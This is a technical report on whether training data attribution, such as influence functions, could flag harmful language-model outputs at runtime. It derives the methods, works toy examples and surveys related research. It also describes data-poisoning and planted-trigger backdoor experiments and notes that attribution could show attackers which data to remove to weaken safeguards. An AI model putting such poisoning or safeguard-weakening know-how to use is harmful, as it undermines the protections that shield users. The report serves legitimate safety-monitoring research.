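# Can training data attribution serve as an independent runtime check on harmful model outputs?

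## What training data attribution measures and how it could be used as a runtime check

Training data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a particular output of a machine learning model. Statisticians developed the underlying mathematics in the 1970s and 1980s for small regression models, some with only a couple of dozen data points. Researchers have since applied it to language models, whose training text can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They mostly use it after the fact, to debug a model or clean its data. A more ambitious use would be as a runtime check, which tests each response while the model is in use and stops the dangerous ones.

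Suppose a user persuades a chat model to write instructions for extracting a toxin from a plant. Many developers pass such a response through an output classifier, a separate model they have trained on labelled examples to judge whether a text is harmful. The classifier bases its judgement only on the text and perhaps the prompt. Training data attribution instead aims to identify the training data that produced the response, such as a few posts from a poisons forum or a chapter of a toxicology textbook.

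The two answers can differ. If the model writes the instructions in laboratory shorthand or replaces the toxin's name with a code word, the classifier may miss them, even though the forum posts still made the response possible. A leaflet for nurses on treating the same poisoning could draw on the same textbook chapter and be harmless. An attribution-based check would be useful if it caught the coded recipe without also blocking the leaflet.

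Guide Labs has already tried this kind of tracing on harmful outputs. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), it took text that its language model Steerling-8B had written on weapons, toxic agents and self-harm, including a passage on making smoke bombs at home, and retrieved the documents closest in meaning from 11 billion chunks of training text. The company reported that every harmful output traced to forums, guides and other content in the training data. However, a document can be close in meaning to an output without having caused it.

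### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

"Contributed" needs an exact meaning. The usual one is counterfactual: take one example out of the training data, train the model again, and see how its behaviour changes. That change is the leave-one-out effect. In the definition that *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) gives, it is a difference between two losses:

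effect of z on r = L(r; θ without z) − L(r; θ)

Here r is the response, z is the training example, θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss. For a language model, the loss of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, so an improbable text has a high loss. If removing z from the training data raises the loss on the toxin instructions, z made those instructions more likely.

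Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document in its training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses influence functions, an older tool from robust statistics, to approximate the effect of leaving out one training example from the trained model alone.

Their derivation starts from n training examples and the parameters θ* that minimise the average training loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise it. At a minimum there is no such direction, so ∇R(θ*) = 0. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves to θ* + Δ, and the gradient must be zero there too:

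∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

For a small ε the shift Δ is small, and a straight-line approximation around θ* will do. The first term becomes ∇R(θ*) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. But ∇R(θ*) is zero, and terms that multiply ε by Δ are negligible. What remains is HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ*) = 0, which gives

Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

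Removing z altogether amounts to giving it the extra weight ε = −1/n. The parameters then shift by (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z), and by the chain rule the loss on the response changes by the product of its own gradient and that shift:

L(r; θ without z) − L(r; θ*) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(r)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The product on the right, leaving aside the 1/n, is the influence score of z for r.

The gradient of the loss on training example z gives the strength and direction of z's pull on the parameters. An example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient and so little influence, whereas outliers with a high loss can dominate. The gradient of the response's loss points towards parameter changes that would make the response less likely. The inverse Hessian weights each direction by how freely the parameters can move in it. Removing z moves the parameters little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because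 the other training examples hold them in place, and much further in flat directions. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z.

Sign conventions vary. With the score as written here, a positive number means that training on z made the response more likely. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they track what happens when z gains weight. Under their convention, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a positive value marks an example that raises the loss, which they call "harmful", meaning bad for the prediction. A forum post that helps the model write a toxin recipe therefore counts as "helpful", even though a runtime check would have to find such posts.

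The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached the minimum. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption. The standard fix, damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it has a usable inverse. Koh and Liang tried this on an image network that had not converged, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and a language model has millions of times as many.

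The question "Which data produced this response?" can also have more than one correct answer. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a study from September 2026, found that the same training data can be ranked differently depending on whether influence is measured by removing an example or by changing its weight by a finite amount, even when both effects are computed exactly.

### Leaving out the Hessian

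The simplest variant replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of the two gradients, ∇L(r) · ∇L(z). *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a paper on language tutoring in low-resource languages, states the score in this form, and a positive value again means that the training example lowers the loss. To a first approximation, the dot product measures how much one small training step on z would lower the loss on r.

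A model with two parameters can illustrate what is lost. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5, so the inverse is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 2. The loss surface is steep along the first parameter and flat along the second. The response's gradient is (1, 1), and there are three training examples.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
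| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| C | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For B, the influence score is 1 × 0.25 × 0 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. With 1,000 training examples, removing B should raise the loss on the response by about 0.002, which lowers the response's probability by about 0.2 per cent. The dot product ranks A first and B last, but the influence function ranks B first because B's gradient lies in a direction where the loss curves little. C's score also changes from positive to negative, which means that removing C should make the response more likely.

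Koh and Liang saw the same reversal in real data. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s and scored the training images for one test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help, although many of them actually hurt. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports that the response the inverse Hessian represents is nearly uncorrelated with the effect of a single training step, so treating the dot product as a rough version of the full score would be unwise.

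### The proposed check, step by step

In its simplest form, a check built on these scores would run as follows.

1. Sort the training data into clusters of similar examples, for instance by their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents texts internally.
2. Label some of the clusters dangerous: routes to toxins, say, or working exploit code.
3. For each cluster, compute the gradient of every example's loss, add the gradients up, and multiply the sum by the inverse Hessian. This happens once, before deployment.
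4. When the model produces a response, compute the gradient of the response's loss.
5. Take the dot product of that gradient with each cluster's stored vector. The result is the cluster's total influence on the response.
6. If the total for the dangerous clusters exceeds a threshold, flag the response, and then withhold it or send it to a reviewer.

The gradients can be added up in advance because the score is linear in the training gradient, so the sum of the members' scores equals the score of their summed gradient. If fifty of the two-parameter model's thousand examples were identical to B, their scores would total 100, and the formula predicts that removing them all would raise the loss by 0.1 and cut the response's probability by nearly a tenth. However, the derivation holds for very small changes, and removing a twentieth of the data is a somewhat larger one. Koh and Liang left the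 influence of whole subpopulations as an open question.

Developers would also have to set the threshold by looking at the totals that harmless responses produce, because a total above zero would mean little on its own. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the training gradients cancel out, so the influence scores over the whole training set add up to zero. A positive total for the toxin cluster would then mean that it supports the response more than the rest of the data does. But in practice, training stops short of a minimum. In the *AFRILANGTUTOR* experiments, which used plain dot products, most fine-tuning examples had a positive influence on the validation data. A large cluster could then have a high total simply because of its size.

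### Counting the errors

Such a check can be judged by its miss rate, the share of harmful responses that it lets through, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags. Suppose that 10 responses in 10,000 are harmful, and that a check flags 8 of them along with 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 20 per cent and its false alarm rate is about 1 per cent. Its recall, the share of harmful responses that it catches, is 80 per cent. Despite the low false alarm rate, its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only about 7 per cent (8 of 108).

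Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so one pair of miss and false-alarm rates describes only one threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful cases, which is 0.001 here. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance when half the cases are harmful, but very good when one in a thousand is.

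Attribution research often ranks training examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports an AUPRC of nearly 100 per cent for picking out the harmful examples in a mixed fine-tuning set. The experiment starts from a prompt whose response is already known to be harmful, whereas a runtime check has to determine which responses are harmful.

### Who has proposed safety uses

The fullest discussion is in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report by Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024). The Future of Life Foundation, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, originally commissioned it. The report sketches something close to a runtime check. For each response, the provider's system would look up the three to five most influential training sources, then use them to add missing information, catch factual errors, or discount an answer that rests on an unreliable source such as Reddit.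 The whole process could run inside the company, which avoids what Cheng, Bae and colleagues consider the main obstacle to public access, companies' unwillingness to disclose their training data.

Cheng and colleagues did not include an alarm for harmful responses among the systems they listed. Their closest suggestion was that attribution might show whether a model is drawing strongly on training examples that display "deceptiveness" or "power-seeking". They did not expect the societal benefits of attribution to reduce large-scale risks much, and they warned that better attribution would also speed up the development of more capable models. They were more hopeful about technical safety research, where they compared the potential of attribution to that of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's weights produce its outputs. In mid-2024, they thought efficient and accurate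 attribution on the largest models was two to five years away, or between 2026 and 2029.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using attribution as an auditing tool to trace safety failures to specific content in the pretraining and fine-tuning data. It also notes that most methods scale poorly and often miss some relevant examples, and that no method with a sound theoretical basis existed for reinforcement learning, which developers use in the later stages of training language models.

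Most experiments since then have targeted the training data rather than live responses. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) trace harmful outputs back to unsafe training examples so that those examples can be filtered out. One test in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, retrains models without the 30 examples that a method ranked as most unsafe. In one setting, attribution improved safety more than filtering with the WildGuard classifier did. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses influence to suppress the effect of toxic text during training, but first shows that standard influence functions are ineffective at finding such text.

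Two other projects are relevant to the design of a check. *Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, groups influential training data into coherent clusters using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate, more readable features. This is roughly the first step of the algorithm above. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses attribution to diagnose gaps in a model's refusals. It notes that an attacker could use the same method to learn which training pairs to remove to weaken a model's safeguards.

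### Whether such a check exists

As of December 2026, no one appears to have deployed or tested a check that scores a language model's responses against labelled groups of its own training data and raises an alarm. Several systems do part of this.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, comes closest to a runtime check in speed and scale (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an open language model for passages that match the response word for word. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took about 4.5 seconds per response. The tool ranks the documents it finds with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. It doesn't classify documents as dangerous, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading its matches as causes of the output. The institute built it into its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, according to an announcement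 quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

Commercial products also show users the data behind a response and leave them to interpret it. The chat platform in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) displays the training passages most similar to each chunk of generated text. Seekr's *Training data attribution* service does something similar for fine-tuned models, rating the influence of each influential example as high, medium or low. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) change the model itself so that each prediction passes through a small set of learned prototypes, each tied to a neighbourhood of training examples. Such a model would have its clusters built in. The largest they trained has 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

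Other researchers have built detectors that flag suspicious prompts without tracing the model's answers to training data. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, flag batches of coding prompts by the size of the parameter shift that the model's answers would cause. They do not judge single responses or identify training clusters. *SALLIE* (2026) and GradSafe, an earlier detector described in *JailDAM* (2025), compare incoming prompts with stored examples of unsafe prompts. The detectors' developers assembled those examples, so a match does not show where the model learned its answer.

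### The argument in eight premises

There is no direct test of the check, so this report breaks the case for it into eight premises. All eight must hold, at least to a useful degree, before attribution could serve as an independent safeguard.

1. A harmful output has identifiable sources. If the model pieced the toxin recipe together from general chemistry spread over millions of documents, there is no dangerous cluster to trace it to.
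2. Developers can turn the scores into an alarm. They need a rule that converts a long list of influence scores into one decision, with a threshold that they fix beforehand.
3. The estimates are accurate. In models of the size that people actually use, the highest scores go to the data whose removal would really change the response.
4. The estimates are stable. Training the same model again with a different random seed, or adjusting a technical setting such as the damping constant, does not point to different clusters.
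5. The scores separate harmful responses from harmless ones. The toxin recipe has to score higher on the dangerous clusters than the nurses' leaflet does, even though both are about the same poison.
6. The check is affordable. Computing a gradient for every response must not cost so much, or take so long, that no provider would run it.
7. The scores survive rewording. A recipe in paraphrase, in code words or in another language should still lead back to the same sources.
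8. The errors are independent of a classifier's. Suppose that a classifier misses 10 per cent of harmful responses and the attribution check 30 per cent. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 3 per cent. If the attribution check misses everything that the classifier misses, the figure stays at 10 per cent, and the provider has paid for a second check that catches nothing new. Independence is harder to secure if developers use a classifier to decide which clusters are dangerous, since its blind spots then pass into the labels.

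## Whether a harmful output has identifiable training data behind it

In a weak sense every output has training data behind it, because an untrained model produces gibberish. Removing all the English text from the training set would prevent the toxin recipe, but also the nurses' leaflet. For the first premise to hold, there must be a narrower set of training data that developers can find and label, and without which the model would not have given the harmful answer.

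Sometimes a harmful output clearly comes from an identifiable set of training examples. In an experiment in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which paired a trigger phrase in a particular context with a wrong answer. The model then gave the planted answer to 80.9 per cent of new questions with the same trigger and context. When the researchers retrained it without those 500 examples, the figure fell to 5 per cent. But they had planted the behaviour themselves and nothing else in the data taught it, whereas most harmful outputs have less clear-cut origins.

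### Removing an example, removing a group, changing a weight

Calling training data responsible for an output means comparing the actual model with one trained on different data. Removing one forum post, or the whole forum, tests whether the model could have produced the output without it. Changing a post's weight in training tests how sensitive the output is to that weight, and the influence function calculates this sensitivity for a very small change.

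Removing a document from the training data can have a very different effect from increasing its weight. If fifty other websites carry the same recipe, removing one copy changes almost nothing, but giving that copy a thousand times its normal weight might make the model recite it.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* compares the effect of removing a training example with the effect of giving it extra weight. The researchers first used a logistic regression trained on 20,000 pictures of clothing, a model simple enough to compute both effects exactly. They ranked 1,000 training pictures by each effect and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the smallest weight change, τ was 0.98. With a change 10,000 times larger, it fell to 0.77, and the top 5 per cent of the two rankings shared only 59 per cent of their members. In a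 small neural network trained on photographs, τ was close to zero, although the researchers computed the effect of removal there only locally, around the model they had already trained.

The premise is about removing training examples, while the scores describe the effect of slightly changing their weight. This difference hardly matters for single examples in a simple model, but it matters much more for groups of examples.

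"The output" also needs a definition. If removing the forum makes the model phrase the recipe differently, the loss on the original wording rises, but the user still gets a working recipe. In the clothing experiment, the researchers changed only the measured behaviour, from the loss to the model's raw score for one class, and the two rankings agreed with a τ of just 0.41.

### Two clusters that cover for each other

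Suppose two clusters contain the toxin instructions. Cluster A holds posts from a poisons forum, and cluster B holds scanned pages of an old laboratory manual.

| Training data | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Without A | 0.88 |
| Without B | 0.89 |
| Without A and B | 0.10 |

Removing A lowers the probability by 0.02, and removing B lowers it by 0.01. Removing both lowers it by 0.80, about 27 times the sum of the separate drops, and leaves it at 0.10 instead of 0.87. A test that removed one cluster at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters much, and differences as small as 0.01 could easily be lost in the variation between training runs.

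Influence functions have the same limitation. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that they estimate the effect of removing training data by linearly extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight. The scores that the proposed check relies on are therefore additive and cannot capture a joint effect. Putting A and B into one cluster would not fix the estimate, because the cluster's score would still be the sum of two small numbers.

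Linear regression shows where the joint effect comes from. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, use an exact formula for the change in a fitted slope when a set S leaves the data:

change in slope = W(S) / G(S)

W(S) is the combined pull of the removed examples on the slope, and G(S) measures how firmly the remaining examples hold it in place. If the full dataset provides 100 units of hold, A and B provide 45 each, and each pulls with a strength of 1, then removing either one alone changes the slope by 1/55, or 0.018. Removing both changes it by 2/10, or 0.2, more than five times the sum of the separate effects, because neither example is left to resist the change caused by removing the other. The influence function predicts 0.02 for removing both, a tenth of the true effect, because it leaves the denominator at 100.

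Konrad and Kuschnig call such influence "joint" and call an example "masked" if it looks unimportant until others are removed. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that the ratio of a group's effect to the sum of its members' individual effects has no upper limit. It also describes the reverse, "cancellation", where removing a group has less effect than removing only part of it.

Finding the right group is hard even in small datasets. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking every set of 10 examples out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, and every set of 11 about four and a half years. Starting with the most influential example and adding others one by one can miss it. In their five-point illustration, the most influential point does not belong to the most influential set of three. Their algorithm finds the exact set quickly, but only where the effect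 has this ratio form, as regression slopes do, and no one has such a formula for a language model.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the credit sensibly by averaging each cluster's effect over every order of removal. A's effect is 0.02 if it is removed first and 0.79 if it is removed after B, which averages to 0.405. B's effects are 0.01 and 0.78, which average to 0.395. The shares add up to the full 0.80. But the rule requires a model for every combination of clusters, which means four models for two clusters and more than a million for twenty.

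A and B together are responsible, so this kind of redundancy does not refute the premise. But developers who test clusters one at a time will not discover the redundancy.

### Attribution decay in image generators

A larger training set usually contains more substitutes for any given example. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT studied the effect in diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. According to MIT's announcement, *When AI art has no author* (2026), they found that the more images a model trains on, the less any single image matters to a particular output. They call this attribution decay and published their results in *Nature Communications* in August 2026.

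Testing this by retraining would require a new model for every image removed. Dai and Gifford instead built each generator as an ensemble of smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. To see what the generator would have produced without a particular image, they switched off every smaller model that had trained on it.

The data is divided among the models so that switching off a particular set of them completely removes one source and no other. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier preprint on the method, gives each source, such as a single image or everything by one artist, its own binary code. All codes contain the same number of ones. In an ensemble of four, models 1 and 2 train on a source with the code 1100, and models 3 and 4 do not. Switching off models 1 and 2 therefore removes that source completely, while a source with the code 1010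 is still in model 3's training data. The remaining models then generate the picture again from the same starting noise. Four models can handle six sources in this way, and 22 models, the usual number in the preprint, can handle about 700,000.

The result is exact for the ensemble, but an ensemble is not an ordinary image generator. To check whether their ensembles were a fair substitute, Dai and Gifford compared them with 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data. The two kinds of model produced images of about equal quality by standard measures. The ensembles did poorly with little data but improved faster than the conventional models as the data grew.

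The counterfactual radius of a generated picture is the farthest that removing any single source moves it. Across 24 ensembles, with training sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, the radius shrank as an inverse power of the training set's size.

The effect of removing training images still shrank as the dataset grew when Dai and Gifford held the removed share constant, so the decay doesn't arise only because one image is a smaller share of 160,000 than of 256. They also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale to test whether the ensemble itself creates the redundancy, since it has to work with some of its members switched off, and they found the decay there as well.

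In the preprint, 14 of the 3,731 handwritten digits that one ensemble generated in pure black and white did not change by a single pixel, whichever of 190 groups of training images Dai and Gifford removed. With 8,192 digits in the training set, some generated digits closely matched a training image, yet removing that image made no visible difference. Similarity-based tools like the one from Guide Labs could therefore point to training examples that had little effect on the output.

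The university's announcement overstates the result when it concludes that "the connection itself has disappeared", because the experiments removed only one source at a time. Dai and Gifford acknowledge in the preprint that they did not study removing several sources together. A picture that counts as unattributable could still change if clusters like A and B were both removed. One of their tests shows that removing a large enough group can matter. When they treated each class of image, such as all pictures of one digit, as a single source, removing a class generally made the model produce it less often. Retraining without the class had a similar effect.

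### How far the decay carries over to text

The announcement from MIT leaves open whether language models behave in the same way, though theory gives some reason to expect it. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) models one training example's contribution as c/kᵅ, where k is the dataset size and c and α vary from example to example. When the dataset grows tenfold, an example with α = 1 loses nine tenths of its value, and one with α = 0.5 loses about two thirds. But this formula describes a model's average performance, so a document that contributes almost nothing on average could still be essential to one response.

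Experiments show that text training data contains a lot of redundancy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens. They collected the 50-token passages that a model could complete verbatim from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40 per cent of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) likewise found that a retrained one-billion-parameter model still completed a significant share of the sequences removed from its training data.

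Liu and colleagues could also explain most of the surviving passages. They searched the training data for a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, only about 1 per cent survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. So a set of documents responsible for recited text usually exists, but it is larger than the set of exact copies.

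Some effects of training data do not fade with scale. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters whose training data included documents planted to create a hidden weakness. About 250 such documents compromised all of the models to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If influence simply shrank as the dataset grew, the attack should have been much weaker on the largest model.

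The difference is probably that thousands of faces in a portrait generator's training data can replace any one face, while nothing in clean text could replace a planted trigger. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a similar point from Dai about the painter David Hockney. Even if developers removed all of Hockney's work, parodies and glimpses of *A Bigger Splash* elsewhere in the data might still be enough to generate something like it.

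Language models built from separable parts support the same conclusion. *FlexOlmo* (2025) presents a model whose modules, called experts, train on separate datasets, so that users can switch one off. Without the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well on unrelated tasks. The effect of specialised data also varies by subject. In news writing, a model trained only on the public data scored 76.0, against 80.7 for the model with all its experts. In mathematics, the scores were 8.2 and 48.5. Ordinary text contains many substitutes for news writing but apparently fewer for mathematics.

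The best evidence on dangerous knowledge comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The test questions covered knowledge related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. When the questions came without a list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also stayed far behind the unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens of text on the subject, so the filter had done more than hide knowledge the models still had. For specialised facts in models of this size, the knowledge behind an output does depend on identifiable training data, provided that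 the group of documents considered is large enough.

### Harmless facts, pasted documents and mild examples

The premise is harder to defend when no dangerous document is involved. Suppose that the toxin recipe combines three facts, from a botanical guide, a handbook of solvents and a chemistry textbook. If the model needs all three, removing any one of them lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.10. The individual effects then add up to 2.4, three times the effect of removing all three together. The responsible data is easy to find because, unlike with redundant documents, each removal has a large effect. But nobody would label a botanical guide dangerous, and doing so would cause false alarms on ordinary gardening questions. A capable model may also work out a missing fact from general chemistry, and then removing the handbook changes little.

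Liu and colleagues built an artificial version of this problem from a news article, a tweet and a blog post that were too recent for the models to have seen. They created up to 2,000 fragmentary versions of each. In one variant, every version kept a short chunk of the original and filled the rest with random tokens. After fine-tuning on these, models could complete the original text word for word, although no training example contained it. Removing all the fragments together would show where the text came from, but a person reading them one by one would see mostly noise.

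A document that the user pastes into the conversation is a harder case, because the harmful content was never in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Models trained on filtered data did well when given a passage containing the answer. They had learned to read and summarise during training, and the passage supplied the missing information. An attribution check would either find no dangerous source or point to training text that merely resembled the passage. The same applies when a model looks up the information on the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little danger if the user could have run the search themselves. That is less reassuring if the model also translates the document, corrects its mistakes or fills in a missing step.

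The third difficulty arises when a model picks up a harmful disposition, such as contempt for the user, from very many mild examples. Suppose an abusive reply has probability p = 0.90, and each of 100,000 sneering comments raised its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.00004. Removing one comment would lower the probability by about four in a million, and removing all of them would lower it to 0.14. Because these small effects accumulate, adding them up over a cluster could reveal them. But someone would first have to group the comments and label the cluster dangerous, although hardly any of them would look dangerous alone.

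Removing such data can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. If so, a toxin recipe is much more likely than abusive text to have identifiable training data behind it, and in some cases the "dangerous" data may even have helped the model behave well.

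### What larger clusters restore and what they lose

A defender of the check can reply that the clusters were too small. If A and B are merged, removing the combined cluster produces the full drop of 0.80. Both successful removals from text worked this way. Liu and colleagues had to delete the near-duplicates along with the copies, and O'Brien and colleagues removed every document with the relevant keywords. The cluster has to include the substitutes, and size alone may not be enough, since Dai and Gifford found that attribution decayed even when they removed a constant share of the images.

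Merging also makes a search harder. A thousand clusters form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and testing each one exactly would require training another model. Since influence scores miss joint effects, developers would have to guess from the content which clusters can substitute for each other.

The greater loss is that an alarm would be less informative. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used also caught a good deal of ordinary biology, flagging 9.36 per cent of the documents in the final phase of training. In a milder version of the filter, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half, leaving 4.96 per cent. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents without measurably harming the models' abilities outside biology, so even a cluster of this size is specific to a field. But that cluster would contain the pharmacology behind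 the nurses' leaflet as well as the route to the toxin, so tracing a response to it would establish little more than that the response was about biology.

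## How influence scores can be turned into an alarm

For a single response, an attribution method gives each training example or cluster an influence score, so a large training set can yield millions of scores. Developers can turn these scores into a single decision in at least two ways.

They could flag a response when a large share of its influence comes from clusters they have labelled dangerous. Or they could ignore labels and flag it when its pattern of influence is abnormal, for example when a handful of documents have far more influence than the rest. The first rule appears to have no close precedent. Researchers have tried versions of the second on image, speech and text classifiers, mostly before chat models became common.

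### The dangerous-share rule

Let Iₖ be the total influence of cluster k on a response, where a positive number means that the cluster made the response more likely. The rule flags the response if

share = (sum of max(Iₖ, 0) over the dangerous clusters) / (sum of max(Iₖ, 0) over all clusters) > t

where t is the threshold. Negative scores count as zero, because positive and negative scores could otherwise cancel out in the denominator.

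Suppose there are five clusters, with these influence scores for the toxin recipe and the nurses' leaflet:

| Cluster | Toxin recipe | Nurses' leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons forum | 6 | 0.5 |
| Toxicology textbook | 2 | 4 |
| Nursing guides | 1 | 5 |
| General chemistry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cookery | −3 | −2 |

The positive scores add up to 10 in both columns. If only the forum counts as dangerous, the recipe has a share of 0.60 and the leaflet 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them easily. If developers label the textbook dangerous as well, the shares become 0.80 and 0.45, and the leaflet is only just below the threshold.

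Unlike the plain total in the algorithm described earlier, a share doesn't depend on the size of a response's gradient. Some responses have much larger gradients than others, which multiplies all their scores by the same factor, and dividing by the sum of the scores cancels that factor. But the division also removes information about the scores' absolute size. If a response's scores were all a hundred times smaller, the share would be the same, even though removing the forum would hardly affect the response.

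The share also depends on where developers draw the boundaries between clusters. Suppose the nursing guides' score of 5 for the leaflet is the sum of 9 from hospital manuals and −4 from first-aid pamphlets. Splitting the cluster raises the leaflet's positive total from 10 to 14 and lowers its dangerous share, with the textbook included, from 0.45 to 0.32, even though the leaflet and the model haven't changed. Developers would therefore have to settle the clusters before choosing a threshold.

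The rule needs a label for every cluster in advance, plus a sample of harmless responses to show which shares are ordinary. The labels are harder to produce, because someone has to decide whether a toxicology textbook is dangerous. In this example, labeling it dangerous raises the leaflet's share from 0.05 to 0.45.

### The abnormal-pattern rule

The abnormal-pattern rule needs a measure of how far the highest scores stand out. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, supply one. They first convert each training example's influence score into an anomaly score:

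anomaly score = (influence − median influence) / Q

Q measures the spread of the scores. It is computed by taking the differences between all pairs of scores, sorting them from smallest to largest, and multiplying the one about a quarter of the way up by 2.22. This factor makes Q match the standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. The response's tail score is its κ-th largest anomaly score, where κ is a small number. A runtime check could flag any response whose tail score is higher than, say, 99 per cent of those in a record of normal responses.

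With nine training examples and κ set to 2, a normal response might have the influence scores −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a suspicious one might have −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 20 and 22. In both lists the tenth smallest of the 36 pairwise differences is 2, so Q is 4.44. The normal response has a median of 0 and a tail score of 3/4.44, or 0.68. The suspicious one has a median of 1 and a tail score of 19/4.44, or 4.28.

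The median and Q are useful here because outliers barely change them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the two tail scores would be 1.10 and 1.62, because the 20 and the 22 inflate the standard deviation used to detect them. Using the κ-th largest score instead of the largest prevents a single extreme value from triggering the alarm, but a group of fewer than κ influential examples can then easily go unnoticed.

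This rule needs no labels, but it needs the record of normal responses, and what counts as normal varies. An answer about an obscure village may depend on three documents, while advice on job interviews draws on thousands. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that detection generally improved when they compared an input only with others that the classifier had given the same label. A chat model's responses have no such labels, so developers would have to sort them by subject or find some other basis for comparison. They would also have to rebuild the record whenever they retrained the model.

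The formula does not measure harm. A model that recites a nursery rhyme from a few dozen copies in its training data could have a very high tail score, and it would take a second test to show that the output is harmless.

### Altered images and mismatched neighbours

The earlier of the two closest precedents deals with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, reasoned that the training images that most support a classifier's decision should usually resemble the input. When the input has been altered, the training images that support the wrong label are no longer the ones closest to the input in the classifier's embedding.

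Their detector works in four steps:

1. Compute the influence of the training images on the classifier's decision about the input, and pick out the most helpful and the most harmful ones, between 30 and 500 of each.
2. Rank the training images by their distance from the input in the embedding.
3. Note the rank and distance of each image picked out in step 1.
4. Pass these numbers to a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which decides whether someone has altered the input.

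Cohen and colleagues trained the logistic regression on equal numbers of normal and altered images, so the detector learns what an abnormal pattern looks like from known attacks rather than from normal inputs alone.

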